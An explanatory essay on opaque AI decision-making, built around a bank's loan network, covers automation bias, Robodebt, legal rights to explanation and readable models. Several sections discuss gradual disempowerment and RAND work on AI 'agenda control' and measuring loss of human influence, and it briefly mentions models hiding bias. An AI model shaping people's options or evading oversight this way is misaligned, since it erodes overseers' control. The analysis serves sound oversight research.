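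Hill admits that people can doubt such scenarios, and his argument doesn't depend on them. He also writes that people are racist in predictable ways, but a model might create new ways of being racist and new ways of hiding it. The pneumonia models are a plainer example of a machine making an unfamiliar mistake. Doctors have hunches and biases they can't describe, but it is hard to imagine one sending a patient with pneumonia home because she also had asthma.

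The extreme scenarios matter more to how strict the standard should be. If the bank's network makes a strange mistake, the bank can limit its losses, compensate the applicants and repair the network. Nobody could learn from a mistake that destroyed humanity, so if a system could make one, it would make sense to demand evidence about its inner workings before anyone used it. Someone who thinks such a disaster is impossible can agree with Hill that machines make unfamiliar mistakes and still think testing is enough for a loan network.

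Calling human decision-making "safe" is also too generous, since people have started wars and carried out massacres. Hill could more fairly claim that human dangers are familiar and that societies have had centuries to develop courts, audits and elections to contain them.

Whether people are more uniform than machines depends on whether they are compared with one network or several. If a bank trains two networks on the same loans in a different order, they may misjudge different applicants, so testing one gives limited evidence about the other. But a single network whose weights are fixed will give the same application the same answer every time, while two loan officers may disagree about it, and one officer may be harsher at the end of a long shift.

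Hill concedes that the difference between humans and AI might disappear if there were only one kind of opaque AI, it changed as slowly as people do, and long observation had shown it to be as predictable as they are. The bank could approach these conditions by keeping one network unchanged for ten years. At 200,000 applications a year, it would have a record of 2 million decisions. A loan officer who handled 200 files a day, 250 days a year, would need 40 years to make as many. For familiar kinds of applicant, the bank would know more about the network's behaviour than most employers learn about a loan officer's.

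The record would be less useful in unfamiliar conditions. If a flood closed half the shops in town, the bank's manager could guess how an officer would treat shopkeepers who missed a payment that month. She might be overconfident, but she and the officer both know what a flood does to a shop. The network has only its 20 figures, none of which records a flood. Ten years of ordinary loans would reveal even less about what a far more capable system would do when it first had the power to cause a disaster.

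Few banks would leave a network unchanged for ten years, and each time they retrained it they would have to rebuild much of its track record. So Hill's reply is strongest against models that are new or change often. But he moves too quickly from the instability of AI to a demand for transparency. A bank that retrains its network every month has a reason to test it every month and keep a cap on its lending, but it has a reason to look inside the network only if this could reveal faults that the tests would miss or find too late.

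## Would people keep control if the systems were transparent?

Even if the bank could read its network as easily as its old scorecard, somebody would still have to check the decisions and act on the mistakes. Decades of research on pilots, ships' crews and plant operators show that people do this badly when the machine is usually right. They become complacent, assuming the machine is working and no longer watching it. Even when they do watch, automation bias may lead them to ignore what they can see for themselves.

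Both failings can occur with a transparent machine. A loan officer could check the scorecard's arithmetic for each applicant in a few seconds, but she would probably stop checking after a thousand correct sums.

### Why reliable machines are hard to supervise

Zerilli and colleagues, who also made the double standard argument, call this the "control problem" in *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem* (2019). They build on a 1983 article by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out that engineers give a computer the tasks it does better than people, then ask a person to catch its mistakes. The supervisor cannot keep up with the computer's calculations. After about half an hour, even a highly motivated supervisor cannot keep her attention on a screen where little happens. Her skills also fade from disuse, so she may be out of practice when the machine fails.

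Zerilli and colleagues concentrate on the supervisor's attitude. The more often a system is right, the less carefully people check it. Experts are as prone to this as novices, and training does little to prevent it. Adding a second supervisor may not help either, since each tends to leave some of the work to the other. People notice a larger share of a system's failures when it fails more often, which suggests that reliability causes much of the problem. Transparency would make a system easier to follow, but it wouldn't make supervisors pay attention.

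Inattention changes how good a machine has to be before a bank should use it. If the supervisor never overrules a correct decision, then:

final error rate = machine's error rate × (1 − share of its errors that the supervisor catches)

Suppose the bank's officers, working without a machine, get 5% of decisions wrong, or 10,000 of the 200,000 applications a year. The bank is considering a network that gets 8% wrong, and the board expects an officer to catch half of its errors. That would leave 4% wrong, or 8,000 a year. But if the officer stops paying attention and catches only one error in ten, 7.2% will be wrong, or 14,400 a year, which is more than the officers would get wrong without the network. A network that got only 2% wrong would make 4,000 errors a year even if the officer caught none of them.

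Zerilli and colleagues therefore conclude that, except in special circumstances, nobody should use an algorithmic tool for high-stakes or safety-critical decisions unless it is significantly "better than human" at making them. One exception is a tool that is plainly imperfect but has information people lack. Such a tool doesn't make its users complacent, though it may as it improves.

This standard is sensible but incomplete, because an error rate doesn't measure what kinds of errors a system makes. A pneumonia model could make fewer mistakes than doctors overall and still wrongly recommend sending patients with asthma home.

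Zerilli and colleagues would rather divide a task between people and machines than make people watch machines. Their example is New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, which handles about two million injury claims a year and accepts about 96% of them. In 2018 it planned to introduce a system that could accept straightforward claims but never decline any, and staff would handle the rest. The bank could similarly let its network approve clear cases, up to the lending cap, and give the rest to its officers. The officers would then make decisions instead of watching a screen, though they might come to assume that any file the network passed to them was a bad one.

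### The flat with three bathrooms

A readable model might still help a supervisor who is paying attention. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants estimated the prices of flats in one New York neighbourhood with help from a model that added up weighted features, much as the bank's scorecard does. Some participants saw the weights, while others saw only the predicted price. In the first three experiments, the researchers also varied whether the model used two features or eight. Everyone saw the same flats and predictions, so only the presentation of the model differed.

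The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of how many bedrooms the flat had. This caused little trouble with ordinary flats, but the researchers invented one with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Its two extra bathrooms alone added $700,000 to the predicted price. Anyone who could see the model's weights had enough information to notice the problem.

In the first experiment, people who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions for ordinary flats no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. On the flat with three bathrooms, people who saw the weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who did not.

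| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Did seeing the weights make the large error harder to correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Real New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth, to resemble the rest of the country | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimates before seeing the model | No clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | Some people got a warning that the flat was unusual | Yes without the warning, no clear difference with it |

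The effect was small where it appeared. Judging by the test statistics, seeing the weights accounted for roughly 1% to 3% of the variation in people's answers about the odd flats. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that transparency didn't help than that it does much harm. The participants were also lay people with little at stake, and an experienced estate agent might have noticed the bathrooms at once.

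Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the flat itself. The third and fourth experiments support this and suggest two remedies that don't require understanding the network any better. A bank could ask its officer for her own view of an application before showing her the network's output, and it could build a second program to flag unusual applications.

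The visible weights did help the researchers, who designed the odd flats by reading the model and seeing that it would overvalue bathrooms. They say this would have been harder with a black box. The pneumonia researchers also found the asthma rule by reading a model before anyone used it. Transparency seems more useful to people who examine a model in advance than to people who supervise it one case at a time.

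Language models make the supervisor's job harder in another way, because they can give a fluent explanation for a wrong answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered questions with a language model's help. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. But people relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources, which they could check, or when its explanation was inconsistent, which gave them a visible reason for doubt.

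### Laws that put a person in charge

Many governments allow algorithms to inform important decisions on condition that a person oversees them. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 documents that require or recommend such oversight, including 23 passed or proposed laws. Washington State, for example, lets agencies use facial recognition in certain high-impact decisions only if those decisions are "subject to meaningful human review". Canada requires a human to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk AI.

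Green found that policies that call for human oversight of algorithms seldom cite evidence that people can provide it. Research on how people work with algorithms mostly suggests that they cannot do so reliably. He also thinks these policies can do harm, because a promise of human oversight makes a faulty algorithm easier to adopt and lets the agency and the seller blame the junior employee who approved its output. The bank's officer, who signs 200 files a day, could be blamed in this way.

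Green wants government agencies to justify each algorithm before using it, rather than ban algorithms or let them run alone. An agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision, and show evidence that any proposed human oversight works. It would have to publish this explanation and could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved it. People would then examine the model when they have time to read it and can still reject it. But the agency would need to repeat the review each time somebody retrained the system, and the proposal depends on officials disclosing what they know.

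### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used an automated scheme, now known as Robodebt, to recover what it believed were welfare overpayments. The scheme, which used no learned model, compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency with their income in tax records. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax records often gave only a total for a longer period. If a person didn't supply better evidence, the scheme spread that total evenly over the fortnights.

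A example with simplified figures shows the error. Suppose the benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150. A woman is unemployed for the first 13 fortnights of the year and correctly receives $600 each time. She then finds a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming.

- her income for the year: 13 × $2,000 = $26,000
- averaged over 26 fortnights: $1,000 a fortnight
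- supposed reduction in her benefit: 0.5 × ($1,000 − $150) = $425 a fortnight
- supposed debt: 13 × $425 = $5,525
- actual debt: $0

Averaging a person's yearly income gives the right figure for each fortnight if the income is steady. But many people on benefits move in and out of work, so the average can be wrong for every fortnight even though it is correct for the year as a whole.

When the Federal Court of Australia approved a settlement in June 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy said the government had claimed at least A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts from about 433,000 people. In July 2023, a Royal Commission called the Robodebt scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

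A clerk with a calculator could have found the fault, and several people did. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging in this way did not fit the law. From 2017, members of a review tribunal ruled against debts calculated by averaging. The government did not appeal, though an appeal might have led to a public ruling on the whole scheme. Officials could foresee the errors and had the authority to stop the scheme, but the government kept using the method until November 2019.

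Robodebt shows that a government can fail to correct an automated system that is easy to understand. It is weaker evidence that people lose control to machines, because officials kept control and used it badly. The people without control were those who received the letters and had to look for payslips, some of them years old. Automation mattered mainly because it let the government issue debts without staff first checking each person's earnings with employers.

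Secrecy also contributed, since the government kept the legal advice internal and the tribunal did not publish its early rulings. Green's proposal might have stopped the scheme if it had forced the department to publish a legal justification before sending the first letter. Better methods for interpreting algorithms would not have stopped it, because this algorithm was already a short calculation.

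### Losing control one sensible step at a time

Officials could have switched off Robodebt at any time. In 2025 Kulveit and colleagues described a process they call gradual disempowerment, in which people might lose that ability without any machine breaking a rule or suddenly becoming much more capable. Applied to banks, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. One bank lets a network make its lending decisions, saves the officers' wages, and offers cheaper loans.
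2. Other banks lose customers until they do the same. A board that would prefer to keep its officers may not be able to afford them.
3. As the same thing happens in other industries, companies need fewer people to work or make decisions, and governments depend less on taxes from wages.
4. Institutions serve people partly because they need them. As the need falls, so does people's power to insist that institutions serve them.
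5. People then have less influence with which to change the rules, so the process becomes harder to reverse.

Each bank can have a good reason for its decision, even if all the banks' customers and employees would have preferred a different result. Kulveit and colleagues expect similar changes in culture, where AI would produce much of what people read and watch, and in politics, where an efficient state run by AI might leave citizens little part in governing.

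The argument also applies to transparent systems. If every bank used a scorecard that anyone could read, competition would still reward a bank that sent its letters without paying officers to check them. The argument applies even if AI systems do exactly what their owners want, because a network that did so would help its bank undercut rivals.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out resistance. They include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down, as though people would watch their influence disappear without organising against it. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. Green mentions protesters who carried signs saying "Families over Algorithms", which is some evidence of such resistance. Still, Jedlička thinks that the expectation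 of advanced AI could itself cause serious social conflict.

This objection is stronger against the claim that gradual disempowerment is inevitable than against the claim that it is a risk. People have to notice a loss of influence before they resist it, and they need enough influence left to succeed. Robodebt can support either side. Welfare recipients, lawyers and tribunal members pushed back, and the government gave up the method. But this took years, although the error was simple and the government had received a legal warning before the scheme began.

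*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad at all. It argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that a system that shared their aims might handle difficult problems better than they do. Such a system might even give people more effective control of their situation, and they could deal with problems as they arose. The bank's customers might be better off with a fair network than with careless officers. But even with good results, people would still need some way to intervene if the system's aims later turned out to be slightly wrong, or if they changed their minds about what they wanted.

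### Measuring who decides

If people lose influence gradually, it would help to measure the loss before it becomes permanent. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose a way to do this using social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. A decisive coalition is a group whose members can settle a question if they agree, and it is minimal if losing any member would stop it from being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux suggest tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and how many of their members are human.

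Suppose the bank has a lending committee of five, which decides by majority vote. Any three members are enough to win, so there are ten minimal coalitions. If the bank replaces the human members with AI systems one at a time, the numbers change as follows:

| Humans | AI systems | All-human coalitions of three | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
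| 3 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

After the first two replacements, the humans can still outvote the AI systems by voting together. After the third, they cannot, and the AI systems can win without them. The smallest winning coalition has three members throughout, so the bank would miss this change if it measured only coalition size.

Moon and Boudreaux define the end state of this process as a single minimal coalition that can settle every question. A human dictator would also fit that definition, so an auditor would need to know who belongs to each coalition as well as how many there are.

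AI can also reduce people's influence without taking any seats on a committee. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux describes "agenda control", in which an AI system shapes the options people see. The bank could keep five humans on its committee but let the network choose which ten of the day's 800 applications they see. The committee would still have ten all-human coalitions, but its members would never see the other 790 applications.

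Boudreaux also suggests tracking how often people override a system, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks the system handles. Override rates are hard to interpret on their own. If the bank's officer changes 1% of the network's decisions, the network may be excellent or she may have stopped reading the files. The bank could find out by planting some wrong decisions. If it plants 100 and she corrects 15, she is probably catching about 15% of errors of that kind. Zerilli and colleagues think such "catch trials" are promising, partly because they keep supervisors alert, but want more research before anyone relies on them.

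RAND is developing "agency audits", which would assess how a new AI model might affect human decision-making. Until researchers test these audits on real institutions, nobody can say how early they would detect a loss of influence. The committee example is easy because its voting rule is written down. Deciding who belongs to a decisive coalition would be much harder in a company where staff have the formal right to refuse an AI system's advice but nearly always accept it.

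### What opacity would add

Opacity could make gradual disempowerment harder to notice. If the bank used its scorecard to choose ten applications for the committee, any member could read the weights and see that people who had recently changed jobs would rarely appear. If the bank used the network instead, members would have to look for such patterns in the applications left out. The bank could give the committee a random sample of those applications every week, but, as with the bank's other tests, the committee would find only common patterns that somebody recognised.

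Opacity could also make the process harder to reverse. Boudreaux warns that the loss of skills and the cost of removing AI from many connected institutions could hinder a reversal. A bank that had dismissed its officers but used a scorecard would still have a written rule for new staff to study and criticise, whereas one that had used only the network would have 3,651 numbers and a record of past decisions. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations check whether they could restore human decision-making. The bank could have a few officers decide some applications every month without seeing the network's answers, which would keep them in practice and show whether they could still do the work.

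## What do people lose when they cannot follow the decisions made about them?

Keeping a few loan officers in practice would help the bank control its network, but it would do little for the woman whose loan the bank refused. She never controlled how the bank lends, but under the old scorecard she could work out what to do next. She scored 22 and needed 40, so she could wait until her missed payment was more than two years old, gain 20 points and qualify. If the network refuses her, she doesn't know whether to wait, save more or stay longer in her job, and she has nothing specific to dispute.

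Someone turned down by a bank can at least try another. People usually have no such choice when a tax office or a court decides about them, and some philosophers think that public bodies therefore owe them more than banks do.

### Government by algorithm

Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*, uses the word "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms collect and organise the information behind decisions, and so limit what the people in the system can do. He doesn't mean that computers have seized power. A tax office is partly an algocracy if a program picks the people to audit, even if an inspector signs every letter. His argument runs roughly like this:

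1. Legitimate public decision-making must allow people to take part in it and to understand it.
2. Increasing reliance on algorithmic systems leaves less room for both.
3. Therefore this reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

The first premise depends on what gives a government the right to issue binding decisions. Some philosophers look only at results, and others only at whether the procedure treats people properly. Danaher thinks both matter. Looking only at results would let a court justify treating witnesses cruelly whenever this made its verdicts more accurate, while looking only at procedure would make a respectful process acceptable even if it plainly led to bad decisions.

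He illustrates the second premise with Amazon's warehouses, where a program assigns each item to whatever shelf has room. The workers know that this saves space, but they cannot find anything without the program's directions. He fears that public administration could likewise start with simple programs and end with a tangle that nobody can follow.

Danaher thinks a state that coerces people has to treat them as equals, so taxpayers must be able to examine and criticise the factors a program uses to look for likely tax evaders, though they don't need to follow every calculation. A government might reply that taxpayers already know the main thing, which is what the program looks for, but Danaher thinks this is too little.

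This demand may be easier to meet than he thinks. A tax office could rerun its model with one figure changed, as the bank can with its network, and publish how much each factor affects the chance of an audit. The first premise is also stronger than his own view supports. If results and procedure both matter, a large gain in accuracy could sometimes make up for a loss of understanding. Opacity would then count against a public decision without automatically making it illegitimate, which is how he treats it when he considers what to do.

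### Can people keep the benefits and still take part?

Danaher doesn't think governments should simply stop using such systems. Understaffed tax offices can use them to find evasion that inspectors would miss, and the recovered tax pays for public services. The systems might also be fairer. He cites the legal scholar Tal Zarsky, who argues that limiting human discretion can protect minorities from officials' prejudices, though Danaher notes that designers can build the same prejudices into a program.

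Danaher then looks for ways to keep the systems and still let people take part. A person could review each decision, but the reviewer may not understand the system either, and if only experts can understand it, citizens will depend on them. Philosophers call rule by those who know most "epistocracy", and Danaher doesn't consider it much of an improvement. Drugs or implants that sharpen the mind might bring ordinary people level with experts, but wouldn't let anyone follow billions of data points. Citizens could also record what officials do, which would give them more data but wouldn't help them understand how a program uses it.

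Finally, he suggests that everyone could have an AI assistant to interpret the other systems, but he worries that people would just defer to it. In chess teams that paired a person with a computer, top players could be at a disadvantage because they second-guessed the computer too often. Many people now have a chatbot as such an assistant. It can help a refused applicant write an appeal, but it cannot tell her why the bank's network refused her unless it has access to the network.

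Danaher concludes, without much confidence, that the best hope is to combine legal review with some way of improving people's understanding. He may be dismissing experts too quickly, because depending on an expert who works for the citizen is different from obeying one who works for the state. People already hire accountants to argue with the tax office, and can fire one who serves them badly.

### A secret formula or one that nobody can follow?

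Danaher separates opacity from "hiddenness", his term for the covert collection and use of people's data. A government could get everyone's consent to use their data and still put it through a model that nobody understands. He lists an owner's secrecy about the model as a separate obstacle to understanding, alongside machine learning and the practice of building new programs on top of old ones.

*State v. Loomis*, a Wisconsin case, was a dispute about secrecy by the company behind the COMPAS risk scores. Prosecutors had charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The judge mentioned a COMPAS report that rated him a high risk when ruling out probation, and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the accuracy of the scores because the company treated its method as a trade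 secret and would not reveal how it weighted the factors.

In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Eric Loomis's appeal against the use of a computer-generated risk score in his sentencing. It reasoned that he could check the facts behind the score, which came from public records and his own answers. But checking that the report gave his age correctly would not have shown him how much his age affected his score.

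An expert for the defence could have explained to the judge exactly what had raised the scores if the company had disclosed its formula. If the court had used a network like the bank's, disclosure would still have let the expert test how much each answer mattered, but she could not have given the judge a short, complete account of the method.

A 2003 American statute requires credit bureaus to tell consumers who ask which key factors lowered their credit score (de Laat, 2017, *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*). Loomis had no such right to learn what had raised his risk score, though he had far more at stake.

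### Planning a life around a decision

People also use explanations to plan. Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, argues that opaque decisions can prevent such planning even when they are accurate and fair. In his example, a government uses a program called GOV-1 to choose people for all its jobs, and no other method picks better candidates. Rejected applicants can ask for a decision by other means, and the government takes responsibility for any mistakes. But nobody knows how GOV-1 weighs the answers on its questionnaire. A student who wants a government job cannot tell whether to aim for high grades or a place on an international exchange, or whether she was wrong to leave the student union to take extra mathematics. She also can't judge how much of her time with friends, or learning the sitar, she would have to give up for the job.

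The example shows that some objections to opacity remain even when decisions are accurate, fair and open to appeal. But on Vaassen's account, the student mainly needs to know which changes in her answers would change the result, and the government could test that without looking inside GOV-1. He thinks the government should report patterns that hold widely, such as a degree being almost always necessary, but needn't tell her that a Twitter name without numerals slightly helps one narrow group of applicants.

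Advice on how to reverse a decision should describe more than one way to succeed. Programs that generate this advice often look for the smallest change that would reverse the decision, but what counts as small depends on the person. One borrower may find it easier to get a better-paid job than to move house, while another may find moving easier.

GOV-1 stays the same while the student prepares, but *Freedom under algorithms* (Donoghue, 2025) considers workers whose algorithmic managers keep changing. Companies such as Uber and Lyft use learned models to help set pay and assign rides, and they can deactivate a driver's account, which in effect dismisses the driver. Drivers often describe these decisions as random. The models aren't literally random, but a driver who doesn't know what will get her dismissed has much the same trouble planning as if they were.

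A 2023 survey of 810 Uber and Lyft drivers found that two-thirds had experienced a temporary or permanent deactivation. Driving was the main source of income for 81%. After deactivation, 18% lost a car and 12% lost their home. These figures may not hold for drivers in general, because Rideshare Drivers United, which campaigns for drivers, helped run the survey, and drivers with a grievance may have been more likely to answer.

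The uncertainty can also make a formal right less useful. Uber's policy allows drivers to cancel a trip for safety reasons without penalty, but researchers have found that some drivers accept passengers they consider dangerous because they fear deactivation.

An explanation after the event helps these workers less than it would help the student. A company might tell a driver that three more trips on Friday evening would have earned her a £75 bonus, but by the next Friday the model may have changed. A British drivers' union has asked for a fixed rate of £2.50 a mile plus 50p a minute. The driver would then know in advance that a six-mile, 20-minute trip would pay £25 (£15 for distance and £10 for time), however complicated the program that sent her the passenger.

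Donoghue probably blames algorithms for too much of the problem. Drivers fear deactivation partly because, as independent contractors, they have little protection against dismissal, and a human manager with the same power could frighten them too. He also argues that workers can read a human manager's moods and habits but can't read a program in the same way. He is surely partly right, but experiments by Bonezzi and colleagues suggest that people overestimate how well they understand human decision-makers. Companies also choose some of this opacity. They could publish the grounds for deactivation and promise to warn drivers first, without explaining their pricing models.

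### Medicine that decides what is good for you

A patient can also lose the chance to judge a treatment by her own priorities. Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, imagine Alice, who has advanced cancer and wants to live until her granddaughter's birth in six months. Her doctor, Bob, thinks chemotherapy would suit her best, but an algorithm recommends palliative care, which would relieve her symptoms without trying to prolong her life. The algorithm aims to maximise quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in poor health as less than a full year. Bob can't say why it made this recommendation, but he follows it because studies show that its advice leads to better results on average than doctors' unaided judgement.

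The algorithm may be very good at maximising quality-adjusted life years, but Alice cares about being alive for the birth. It may have predicted that chemotherapy would make her suffer badly, in which case she might agree with it. It may have predicted that she would die before the birth even with treatment, or it may have given the birth no weight. Alice would respond differently to each reason, and she doesn't know which one applies. Muralidharan and colleagues call this machine paternalism because it revives the old practice in which doctors decided what was good for their patients.

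They think it would be paternalistic even if the advice were right. They compare it to a doctor who has known a patient for thirty years and correctly tells her, "Trust me", without discussing the options. The patient has good evidence that the treatment suits her, but the doctor has still made her decision for her.

The hospital could ask Alice about her values first and enter her answers into the algorithm, but a questionnaire that covered everything she might care about would be too long to use, and her priorities could change next week. Muralidharan and colleagues propose a second program that would state reasons for the recommendation, such as "chemotherapy would add only six months and cause moderate discomfort". Alice could answer that six months is exactly what she wants. They think the patient needs a sound argument that connects the treatment with her values. They don't require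 the second program to give the first program's actual reasons, which may not supply such an argument.

This is sensible for values but riskier for facts. The hospital consulted the algorithm because it predicts better than Bob does. If the second program's figure of six months doesn't come from the first program's calculation, Alice may decide how to spend her last months using an estimate no better than Bob's. It would be safer to use the algorithm for predictions, such as her chance of living six months with and without chemotherapy, and let Alice decide what those months are worth. Muralidharan and colleagues reply that hospitals already use systems that recommend treatments and are unlikely to stop. That may be true, but it doesn't justify designing the next system the same way.

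### Is an accurate decision better than an explained one?

Many people might accept some opacity in return for better decisions. In *Inscrutable processes*, Ferreira argues that guidance can be appropriate even if nobody can explain it. A child who avoids a hot stove only because her parents told her to is as safe as one who understands burns. Similarly, a bank manager can rely on an algorithm that sorts business loans well. It may use evidence that people find hard to weigh, such as customer reviews, and so help businesses with too little financial history for an ordinary credit score. If the manager used only methods she understood, some of these businesses might never get a loan.

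An example with invented figures shows how strong this argument can be. Suppose a readable scorecard would wrongly refuse 5,000 applicants a year, and an opaque network 2,000. Applicants refused by the scorecard get 40% of these refusals overturned on appeal because they know the reasons, while those refused by the network get only 10% overturned.

- wrongful refusals left by the scorecard: 5,000 × 0.60 = 3,000
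- wrongful refusals left by the network: 2,000 × 0.90 = 1,800

Appeals would have to correct 64% of the scorecard's mistakes for the scorecard to do as well as the network. Someone who cared only about getting the right answer, and didn't know whether either system would misjudge her, should choose the network.

But the figure of 2,000 would be hard to establish, since a bank rarely learns whether someone it refused would have repaid. Appeals are one of the few ways to find out, and they work less well when applicants don't know what to challenge. Ferreira also assumes that the process succeeds, and writes mainly about people who follow guidance, such as the manager. But the bank is using the guidance to decide about the applicant, and she may want to know whether she is one of its mistakes. He also accepts that people who don't understand a process struggle to extend it to new cases, and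 that for some purposes, perhaps including legal judgments, good results without understanding are not enough.

A right of appeal can also be worth little in practice. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, describe reports that American states had failed to tell people that an algorithm had made a decision about them, to give adequate reasons, or to explain how to appeal. In a survey of 519 social media users, 230 had appealed a platform's decision to remove content or suspend an account, and many had trouble. Some got no instructions, and others never got an answer.

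Lyons and colleagues also distinguish between explanations that help people change their circumstances and procedures that let them challenge a decision. A loan applicant who missed a payment can use a list of changes that would get her the loan next time. If the bank has confused her with somebody else, the list won't help, because she needs someone to correct the record. In 65 submissions to the Australian government about its proposed AI ethics principles, people and organisations disagreed about what a right to contest decisions involves, but they generally wanted the same procedures as for human decisions. Most of the submissions came from universities and businesses, so they may not reflect the views of the people most affected by such decisions.

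### Who should see the model?

de Laat starts from the position that institutions should disclose everything to everyone, including the data, the model and how they use it. He retreats from this because publishing the data would expose people's private details, companies want to protect their trade secrets, and people could cheat a model if they knew how it worked. A complex model might also tell the public very little. He concludes that only oversight bodies should see everything, under a duty of secrecy, while each affected person should get a full explanation of her own decision. He also wants engineers to prefer models that people can interpret, even at some cost in accuracy.

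His worry about cheating and Vaassen's case for helping people to plan apply to different kinds of factors, though both involve people changing their behaviour to get a better result. A hotel owner who learns that guests reward clean rooms will clean the rooms, which benefits the guests. If a tax office treats large gifts to charity as a sign of evasion, an evader who finds out may stop giving and go on evading. The bank can safely tell applicants that paying on time helps them, but it has a reason not to disclose a factor that merely correlates with repayment. Some factors fall in between. Vaassen notes that if GOV-1 favoured members of debating clubs, students might join just for that reason, and membership would then be a weaker sign of their skills.

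Oversight bodies could restore some accountability by finding errors and bias that no single applicant would notice. But the public would have to trust experts who met in private, so citizens would still lack the understanding that Danaher thinks the state owes them.

### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Vaassen followed legal scholars who thought this did not entitle people to an explanation of an individual decision. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that it did.

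A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found the customer's credit too weak. The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had actually used personal data to reach that result. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. If the firm claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

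This is close to the kind of explanation that Vaassen wants, combined with de Laat's solution for trade secrets. It also prevents a firm from satisfying the law with a plausible justification unrelated to what its system did. But the right covers only decisions that are solely automated. In 2023 the Court had held that a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it, so a bank may still owe an explanation even if an employee signs off on the decision without reviewing it. The right probably wouldn't apply if a loan officer actually weighed the application herself.

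The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers some of these mixed decisions. It classes most systems that assess a person's creditworthiness as high-risk. Under Article 86, someone seriously harmed by a decision that relies on such a system can ask the organisation that used it to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop them. Article 14 doesn't give the refused applicant an explanation, and it protects her only if the overseers do their job, which they often fail to do when the machine is usually reliable.

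These high-risk duties have not yet taken effect. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act but depends on the same high-risk classification, so lawyers may disagree about whether anyone can rely on it before December 2027. Until then, an applicant refused by an automated system has a firmer claim to an explanation under the GDPR than under Article 86.

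## How much of a modern model can be read today?

A legal right to an explanation is limited by what the bank can find out. If its engineers cannot tell how the network used an applicant's data, no court can make them explain it to her. How much they can find out depends heavily on the model. Some learned models are simple enough for anyone to understand at a glance, but large language models have billions of adjustable numbers, and researchers can read only parts of them.

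### Models simple enough to read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that engineers should avoid the problem by building readable models from the start. Her best-known example is a rival to COMPAS, the secret program behind Eric Loomis's risk score. A method called CORELS searched records from Broward County, Florida, for rules that predict whether someone will be arrested within two years. This is the whole model:

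1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Nobody wrote these rules. CORELS found them by looking for the list with the lowest value of:

share of past cases the list gets wrong + λ × number of rules

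The engineer sets λ, the penalty for each extra rule. If λ is 0.01, a further rule is added only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point.

On the Florida data, these rules made about as many mistakes of each kind as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. A long form also gives clerks more chances to make typing errors. If each entry independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is about 73% for 130 factors (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) and about 3% for the three that CORELS needs.

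A readable model can still be unfair. The first rule predicts an arrest for every 19-year-old man, even if he has no earlier offences. But his lawyer can see this and object without hiring an expert.

Rudin argues that a model can be readable without being less accurate, though many engineers assume otherwise. She writes that neural networks often do no better than much simpler models when the data are a table of meaningful facts. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the methods' results differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Her team improved its predictions much more by reading the models to find faults in the data and then correcting them.

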